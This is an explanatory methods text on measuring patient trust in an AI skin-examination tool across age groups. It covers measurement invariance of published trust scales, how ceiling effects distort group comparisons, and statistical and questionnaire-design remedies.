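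A scale can measure trust the same way across groups for one kind of system but not for another. The items in all five scales are about chatbots or AI in general, so even the gender result for the Human-AI Trust Scale may not hold for a tool that examines skin. If the hospital borrows items from any of these scales, it should still run the full sequence of tests on its own younger and older patients.

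| Scale and study | Sample | Groups tested | What the tests support | What the researchers compared | Whether the tests permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI Trust Scale, Sun and colleagues | 1,426 adults in China and the US | Gender | Equal loadings, intercepts and error variances | Average trust | Yes |
| Human-AI Trust Scale, Sun and colleagues | Same | Country | Equal loadings, with only some intercepts equal | Membership of trust profiles | Only if the scores correct for the faulty items |
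| Emotional Trust in AI Scale, Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues | 605 students at one Peruvian university | Men and women | Little, because the starting model fits poorly | No averages | Does not arise |
| Distance-learner scale, Üstün and colleagues | 412, 307 and 118 students in Türkiye | Gender | Equal loadings | Average total scores | No, because intercepts are untested |
| Emotional-support study, Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 1,343 chatbot users in seven countries | Gender, age, region, social status, education | Equal loadings, with the weakest fit for region | Paths to trust and to use | Yes for paths, but not for averages |
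| Chinese public-trust scale, Lai and colleagues | 934 adults in China | None | Nothing about groups | No groups | Does not arise |

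## Detecting and correcting ratings that cluster at the top

Even if both age groups read every item in the same way, the hospital cannot compare them properly when many patients choose the highest rating. Suppose the comfort items run from 1 to 5 and two patients both tick 5. One is fairly comfortable with the biopsy tool, and the other would have ticked 7 if the form had offered it. Researchers call this clustering at the highest rating a ceiling effect, and clustering at the lowest rating a floor effect. Trust questionnaires can have both. Patients who see nothing deceptive or harmful in the tool give the distrust items the lowest rating, which becomes the highest when the hospital reverses those items to calculate a combined score.

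### Signs of a ceiling

For every item, the hospital should count the share of each age group that chose the highest rating, because the share for the whole sample can hide differences between groups. *Breaking the Ceiling* (2026), a University of Haifa study, asked 510 American adults to rate their aversion to cockroaches from 1 to 7. Overall, 23 per cent chose 7, compared with 14.5 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women.

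A ceiling also changes the shape of the ratings. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) describes the typical pattern as a high average, a small spread and negative skew, with a tail of low ratings below the cluster. The table shows how this pattern develops, assuming that each group's attitudes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and that the scale records every attitude above 5 as 5.

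| True average | Share at the maximum | Observed average | Observed standard deviation | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7% | 3.47 | 0.94 | −0.3 |
| 4.0 | 16% | 3.92 | 0.87 | −0.6 |
| 4.5 | 31% | 4.30 | 0.74 | −1.0 |
| 5.0 | 50% | 4.60 | 0.58 | −1.6 |

By convention, skew beyond −0.5 is moderate and skew beyond −1 is high. Ratings cluster even more when patients have to tick whole numbers. If patients round to the nearest number, everyone above 4.5 ticks 5, and the share at the maximum rises to 50 and 69 per cent in the last two rows.

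A hospital with many clinics, or with several years of skin checks, can also compare the average and spread of ratings across clinics or years. If the spread is smallest where the average is highest, a ceiling effect is the likely reason. Sometimes averages alone can rule out a ceiling effect, as on the Emotional Trust in AI Scale, where item averages ranged from 2.90 to 3.26.

### How much clustering is too much

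The usual rule is that a questionnaire has a ceiling effect if more than 15 per cent of respondents get the highest possible score. It comes from health research, where *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), by Caroline Terwee and colleagues, made it a standard check. They took the figure from a 1995 article by Colleen McHorney and Alvin Tarlov on whether health surveys were precise enough to follow individual patients.

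Many researchers still use 15 per cent of respondents at the top of the scale as the limit for a ceiling effect, as in *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older Japanese patients with spinal fractures. Others set the limit at 10 per cent (*German validation of three ethics questionnaires*), 20 per cent (*Development and psychometric evaluation of a quality of life questionnaire*) or 30 per cent (*Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire). The result also depends on which scores count as the top. In *The patient enablement instrument for back pain*, 2.7 per cent of 261 patients had the maximum score, but 29.9 per cent were at the top under a broader definition that included some scores below the maximum.

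Any fixed limit also treats long and short questionnaires differently. Suppose half the patients choose the top rating on any given item, and the attitudes behind any two items correlate at 0.5. One patient in six (17 per cent) will choose the top rating on every item of a five-item scale, but only one in thirteen (8 per cent) will do so on a twelve-item scale. Only the longer scale passes the 15 per cent rule, although the items on both have the same ceiling. The rule is too strict for single items, because 20 per cent of patients would choose the highest of five options even if all five were used equally often.

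Ayasse and Bocell, in *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options?*, used a simulation to test the idea of a threshold. They generated 500 people with a normally distributed condition, gave them questionnaires whose response options did or did not match the range of the condition, and measured the bias in the total scores. The bias depended on the number of response options and the number of skewed items, as well as the share of people at the top. They counted bias as a problem only when it exceeded half a standard deviation. This criterion is lenient, since the group in the table above with half its members at the maximum loses 0.40 standard deviations and would pass.

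The hospital should therefore work out how much a ceiling could distort its comparison. If it is looking for age gaps of about 0.2 points, it can accept a loss of 0.08 points in a group with 16 per cent at the maximum, but not a loss of 0.20 points in a group with 31 per cent.

### Gaps and gains that come out too small

Suppose older patients' true average is 4.5 and younger patients' is 5.0. The observed averages are 4.30 and 4.60, so the 0.5-point gap appears to be 0.3 points.

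Comparing improvements is riskier, because a ceiling can make groups appear to improve by different amounts when they don't. Suppose older patients start at 3.5 and younger patients at 4.5, and a leaflet explaining the tool raises everyone's trust by 0.5.

| | True average before | True average after | Observed before | Observed after | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.47 | 3.92 | 0.45 |
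| Younger patients | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.30 | 4.60 | 0.30 |

The hospital would report that the leaflet works 50% better for older patients, and might stop giving it to younger ones. A ceiling can also hide a real difference. If the leaflet had raised younger patients' trust by 0.8 points, their observed gain would have been 0.43, and the hospital would have concluded that the leaflet worked equally well for both groups.

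Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the ratings removes most of the false difference. The gains become 0.49 standard deviations for older patients and 0.45 for younger ones, because the ceiling shrinks both the gain and the standard deviation. Researchers who report only standardised effects will therefore often avoid this error. But the hospital cannot tell from the standardised figures whether younger patients' ratings vary less because of the ceiling or because younger patients agree more.

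### Reliability and correlations

A ceiling weakens the correlations between items, because patients at the top of the scale give the same rating even when their attitudes differ. This lowers Cronbach's alpha, for example in a scale of five items whose uncapped ratings would correlate at 0.5.

| Share at the maximum on each item | Correlation between two items | Alpha for the five items |
|---|---|---|
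| None | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Alpha falls slowly at first as ratings cluster at the top, so a respectable alpha does not rule out a ceiling. When nearly everyone gives the top rating, alpha can collapse. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* (Russ, Mross and colleagues, 2025), 20 patients at a German hospital tried an AI system that interviews people, records their vital signs and suggests how urgent their case is, then rated its usability on ten statements. They uniformly agreed with the positive statements and disagreed with the negative ones. Alpha was only 0.44, which Russ and colleagues attribute to the lack of variation in the answers. The patients found the system easy to use, but the scores are a poor guide to which of them found it easier.

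A ceiling can also change the observed correlation between cognitive and affective trust. Suppose the underlying correlation is 0.6 in both age groups, close to the 0.59 that Sun and colleagues found for generative AI. Older patients' underlying cognitive trust averages 3.5 and younger patients' averages 5.0, and neither group has a ceiling on affective trust. The observed correlation is then 0.59 for older patients and 0.51 for younger ones. The hospital might conclude that younger people separate feelings from judgements more, when the correlation is lower only because half of them gave the tool full marks for competence.

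In severe cases, items group together by how easy they are to agree with instead of by content. Suppose 90 per cent of patients tick 5 on "The tool is reliable", half tick 5 on "I feel at ease following its advice", and all other answers are 4. The two items cannot correlate above 0.33 even if both reflect the same attitude. If the cognitive items are mostly easy and the affective ones mostly hard, a factor analysis could find two factors where only one exists.

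Researchers can also blame too much on a ceiling. *Breaking the Ceiling* describes an earlier survey on fear of insects, in which 47 to 50 per cent of people chose the highest of seven ratings. The survey's researchers expected more fearful people to use more insecticide, but they found no meaningful correlation and suggested that the ceiling had hidden one. Yet even if they had recorded only whether each person chose the top rating, a true correlation of 0.30 would have been measured as about 0.24. A ceiling of that size would hide the relation completely only if the relation existed solely among the most fearful people.

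### False failures in invariance tests

A ceiling can make an invariance test reject items that work the same way in both groups. In a standard factor model, an item's apparent loading in a group is its true loading multiplied by the share of the group below the ceiling. Items therefore seem weaker in groups with more people at the ceiling.

In the next example, both items have a loading of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 in both age groups. Younger patients trust the tool one unit more than older patients. An "easy" item is one that most people agree with, such as "The tool is reliable".

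| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients' true average | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Younger patients' true average | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Older patients at the maximum | 21% | 2% |
| Younger patients at the maximum | 50% | 12% |
| Apparent loading, older patients | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Apparent loading, younger patients | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Observed gap between the groups | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The true gap is 0.8 points on both items. With a large sample, the tests for equal loadings and intercepts would flag the easy item, and the hospital might conclude that "reliable" means something different to younger people. If every item had the same ceiling, the scale could pass the test for equal loadings and still understate the gap in trust. A scale can also pass that test when a response style affects every item.

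Gitta Lubke and Bengt Muthén showed in 2004, using derivations and simulated data, that models that treat ratings as continuous can distort the factor structure differently in each group. In a single group, the distortion may be small enough to ignore if the items have enough response options and little skew. When researchers compare groups, each group's average determines how much its structure is distorted, so a real difference in trust can look like a difference in how the items work.

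Models that treat ratings as ordered categories avoid this problem, but they need responses in every category. If 150 younger patients have a true average of 5.0, only about one of them will choose 1 or 2. That leaves almost no data for estimating the boundary between 2 and 3 in this group, and the software may fail to fit the model if a category is empty. Researchers usually respond by merging the lowest ratings in both groups. But if older patients average 3.5, merging ratings 1 to 3 puts half of them in one category, which creates a floor effect in that group.

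### Why trust ratings pile up

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original form of the Trust in Automation Scale skews answers toward positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The scale's negative statements come first, and someone who has just disagreed with five criticisms of a system may feel they should praise it to be consistent. The hospital can guard against this by putting the items in random order. A bias toward positive ratings does not necessarily create a ceiling, however. The good phone-plan assistant in the experiments by McGrath and colleagues averaged only 5.05 out of 7, which leaves room for higher trust.

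Items that are easy to agree with also cause ceilings. For example, few patients at a respected hospital will disagree that a tool's developers mean well. In the German emergency-care study, a subscale on the developers' intentions averaged 4.40 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.74. If the underlying attitudes were normally distributed, about 40 per cent of patients would be at the maximum and the average underlying attitude would be about 4.7, though this is a rough estimate from only 20 people. The same patients' ratings of reliability and competence averaged 3.62, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The maximum is more than three standard deviations above that average, so these ratings show no sign of a ceiling.

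The difference between the two subscales is also evidence that politeness did not determine every answer, but courtesy can still raise ratings. Patients may not want to criticise a tool in front of the nurse who has just used it, particularly if they expect to come back next year. People who readily trust others also tend to agree with statements of any kind, so the most trusting patients may also overstate their trust the most.

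Recruitment may matter even more. Russ and colleagues approached 25 patients, and five declined because they were not interested. The researchers warn that the 20 who took part may have been unusually open to new technology. If the other five had taken part and rated the developers' intentions at 2.5 on average, the overall average would have been about 4.0 instead of 4.4.

Patients can also reach the top of a scale before their trust stops growing. Haqiqatkhah describes people who decide early on what the top of a scale means and later feel something stronger. A patient who gives the top rating of 5 after her first scan cannot show that she trusts the tool more after it finds an early melanoma.

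### Ceiling or real trust

A cluster at the top can be accurate. If nearly all patients are completely at ease with the tool, the hospital should report that, and a better questionnaire would not spread out their ratings. Some scales also have a natural end. Haqiqatkhah's example is smoking, since nobody can smoke fewer than zero cigarettes. Similarly, a patient with no suspicion at all belongs at the bottom of the distrust scale.

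*Feasibility of 4 patient-reported outcome measures in a registry setting*, a Danish study, reports how about 6,000 hip-replacement patients rated their health on several measures. On an index built from five questions about problems such as pain and difficulty walking, 45.8 per cent got the best possible score. When the patients rated their overall health from 0 to 100, fewer than 15 per cent gave the maximum. At least three in ten patients therefore reported no problems on the index but rated their overall health below 100. The index could not separate them from patients who rated their health at 100, although part of the difference may come from the two measures asking about different things.

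The hospital can run a similar check by asking every patient one additional, demanding question. If the answers vary among patients who gave 5 to all the comfort items, and predict who follows the tool's advice, the ceiling was hiding real variation. To check whether patients give high ratings out of courtesy, the hospital can ask some of them to rate a fictional tool that often misses tumours. If patients also give that tool a 5, their ratings don't reflect their trust.

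### Fixing the questionnaire in advance

A ceiling effect is easiest to deal with when it is found in the pilot. Researchers often respond by adding response options, but this helps only up to a point. If patients' true average is 4.5 on a five-option item, and they would spread more options evenly over the same range of attitudes, their average on a seven-option item would be 6.25, which is proportionally just as close to the top.

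| Version of the item | Share choosing the top rating |
|---|---|
| 5 options | 50% |
| 7 options | 39% |
| 11 options | 29% |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 17% |
| 5 options, with wording that lowers the average by one point | 16% |

These are best cases for the longer scales. The Haifa researchers argue that people with intense feelings often choose the maximum however many options there are. A new format can also make answers harder to compare across devices and with earlier results. Researchers can instead replace the labels near the top, so that the positive half of the scale offers "fairly", "very" and "completely" at ease while the negative half has only one or two labels. This gives trusting patients more choices and wary patients fewer, so it is a poor choice if the older group is the wary one.

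An item that is harder to agree with reduces clustering more than several extra response options do, but it can change what is being measured. "I would follow the tool's advice even if my dermatologist disagreed" will get fewer high ratings than "I feel comfortable relying on this tool". It also measures how much patients trust their dermatologist, so a sensible patient might reject it while trusting the tool completely. "I would feel completely at ease with this tool's advice even if I had to wait a week to ask about it" is closer to measuring comfort.

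Questionnaires made only of hard items have ratings that cluster at the bottom. In *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)*, 30.5 per cent of patients scored near the top of an established health index and 2.1 per cent near the bottom. On a newer index, 2.1 per cent scored near the top and 41.8 per cent near the bottom. The hospital needs a mixture of easy and hard items, especially if the two age groups differ in trust.

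Mixing positive and negative statements offsets the habit of agreeing, but it does little to reduce clustering among patients who truly trust the tool. They will agree strongly with the positive statements and disagree strongly with the negative ones, so all their ratings will be at the maximum once the negative statements are reverse-scored.

#### Adaptive follow-up questions

The Haifa researchers also gave people different questions depending on their first answer. Participants first rated cockroaches as not aversive, somewhat aversive or very aversive. They then described in their own words how they would react to six imagined situations, which were harsher for people who had reported more aversion. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, classified each reply as showing low, moderate or high aversion, worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The researchers added 0, 6 or 12 points according to the first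 answer, so final scores ran from 0 to 24 and a person's replies could partly correct for choosing the wrong starting group.

Scores clustered around 15 to 17, and few people came near the maximum. Classifying all 3,060 replies with both models cost about 70 dollars. The researchers had classified 108 replies themselves, and both models passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human judge.

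The method clearly spreads out people's scores, but this does not show that it ranks people correctly. The researchers advise revising the questions and classification rules until the results have the expected distribution, so a smooth distribution is partly a product of the design. Adding up six classifications also tends to produce a bell shape, even when some of them are noise. The researchers did not test whether the new scores predict behavior, such as buying insecticide, better than the simple rating did.

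The hospital could ask every patient how comfortable she is with the biopsy tool, then ask the most comfortable ones what they would do if it called a changing mole harmless. Six written answers may be too much for patients who type slowly or have poor eyesight, and losing those patients would distort the age comparison. The hospital would also have to check that the language model agrees with human judges equally well for both age groups and for answers in Spanish. It could instead give patients who choose top marks a few harder rating items, which would be simpler and would capture part of the benefit.

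### Models for ratings the hospital already has

If the hospital finds out after the survey that ratings cluster at the top of the scale, it can use a model that treats a top rating as "5 or more" instead of exactly 5.

#### Ordinal models

An ordinal model assumes that ratings reflect a continuous attitude and estimates the thresholds between neighbouring ratings. The cockroach survey shows how this can correct a group comparison. In a normal distribution, the share of people above a threshold determines how many standard deviations the threshold lies from the group's average.

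| | Chose 7 | Threshold for 7 | Chose 6 or 7 | Threshold for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14.5% | 1.06 above average | 32.5% | 0.45 above average |
| Women | 33% | 0.44 above average | 57% | 0.18 below average |
| Gap between men and women | | 0.62 | | 0.63 |

If men and women use the rating scale in the same way, both thresholds should give the same gap, and they nearly do. Women's aversion is about 0.6 standard deviations higher than men's. The ceiling barely affects this estimate because the model uses only the shares above each threshold. The Haifa researchers argue that statistical methods cannot repair a strong ceiling because the survey never recorded the variation at the top. Their argument holds for ranking individuals but applies less to comparing groups.

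Polychoric correlations apply the same reasoning to pairs of items by estimating the correlation between the underlying attitudes. Suppose half the patients tick 5 and half tick 4 on each of two items whose underlying attitudes correlate at 0.6. The ordinary correlation between the ratings is only 0.41, but a polychoric correlation recovers 0.6 if the attitudes are normally distributed. Lai and colleagues used polychoric correlations to analyse their pilot, a suitable method for items with five options. Hirschfeld and von Brachel's *Multiple-Group confirmatory factor analysis in R* explains how to run invariance tests on ordered ratings with free software when comparing groups.

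#### Censored models

Tobit models suit scores with many possible values, such as the average of ten items. The model treats scores below the maximum as exact and a maximum score as censored, meaning that the true value is at or above the maximum. It then estimates the average and standard deviation that make the whole set of scores most likely.

In a normal distribution, 31 per cent of people score more than half a standard deviation above the average. For the group with 31 per cent at the maximum of 5, the average must therefore be half a standard deviation below 5. The standard deviation, estimated from the scores below the maximum, is 1, so the average is 4.5, which is correct. The ordinary average, 4.30, is too low. In the leaflet example, the model would estimate a gain of 0.5 in both age groups.

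A Tobit model adjusts for the ceiling but does not fix faulty items. It also assumes that attitudes above the scale's maximum follow the same pattern as those below it, and the hospital cannot check this assumption from the same ratings.

#### Item response theory

Item response theory models the probability of each rating for a patient with a given level of trust. For the top rating, a common version is:

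probability of the top rating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (trust − b)))

Here b is the level of trust at which half of patients choose the top rating, and a is how sharply the item separates patients above that level from those below it. If a is 2, an easy item might have b = −0.5 and a hard item b = 1.5.

| | Patient with trust of 1 | Patient with trust of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the top rating on the easy item | 95% | 99% |
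| Chance of the top rating on the hard item | 27% | 73% |

The hard item can distinguish these two patients, which the easy item can hardly do. The model gives more credit for a 5 on the hard item than a simple average does, and it shows which levels of trust the questionnaire measures precisely. It can also place patients who answered different items on one scale, as long as everyone answered some of the same items, so it works well with adaptive questions. This version is nearly the same as an ordinal factor model, and it needs large samples and items that work alike in both groups.

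The model has no best estimate of trust for a patient who gives the top rating on every item, because a higher estimate would always fit her answers slightly better. Software handles this by assuming that patients' trust follows a distribution, usually a normal one, so her score depends on that assumption as well as her answers.

### What no analysis can recover

Suppose two hospitals collect identical trust ratings from older patients, with an average of 4.30 and 31 per cent of patients at the maximum of 5. At the first hospital, trust follows a bell curve that extends beyond 5. The patients at the maximum would average 5.64 on a longer scale, and the true average is 4.5. At the second, those patients trust the tool exactly as much as a 5 implies, so the true average is 4.30. Any given model produces the same estimate for both hospitals, so a Tobit model that correctly estimates 4.5 for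 the first is too high for the second.

The ratings also don't distinguish between patients at the top of the scale. A model can estimate how widely these patients vary as a group, but not which of them trusts the tool most. If the hospital wants to identify patients who trust the tool so much that they might ignore a worrying change in a mole, it cannot tell apart those who ticked 5 throughout.

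When a group uses only two ratings, the model can't estimate both the average and the spread of its trust. If all younger patients tick 4 or 5, for example, the hospital has only one proportion, the share who ticked 5. A group with high, uniform trust can produce the same share as a group with slightly lower but more varied trust, so the researcher has to assume a spread before the model can estimate the average.

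The model's correction also treats every 5 as a sign of high trust, even when the patient was only being polite. If a third of the top ratings came from patients who did not want to offend the nurse, the correction would move the average further from the truth. To find out whether this happened, the hospital would have to ask the patients who gave 5s again in private, with harder questions.
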